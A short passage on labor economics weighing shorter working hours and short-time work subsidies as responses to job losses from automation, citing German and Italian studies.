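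Shorter hours could spread the remaining work among more people, but the evidence is discouraging. Jennifer Hunt found that in German industries where unions negotiated shorter weeks between 1984 and 1994, hourly pay rose enough to make up for the lost hours, but employers did not hire more people and may have employed fewer men. Short-time work schemes, in which the government replaces part of the pay for hours an employer cuts, do save jobs in recessions. In Italy, Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that the benefit disappeared once the subsidy ended. Robots would still be doing the work after a recession ended, so paying a factory to keep welders on half time would mostly delay their search for other work.
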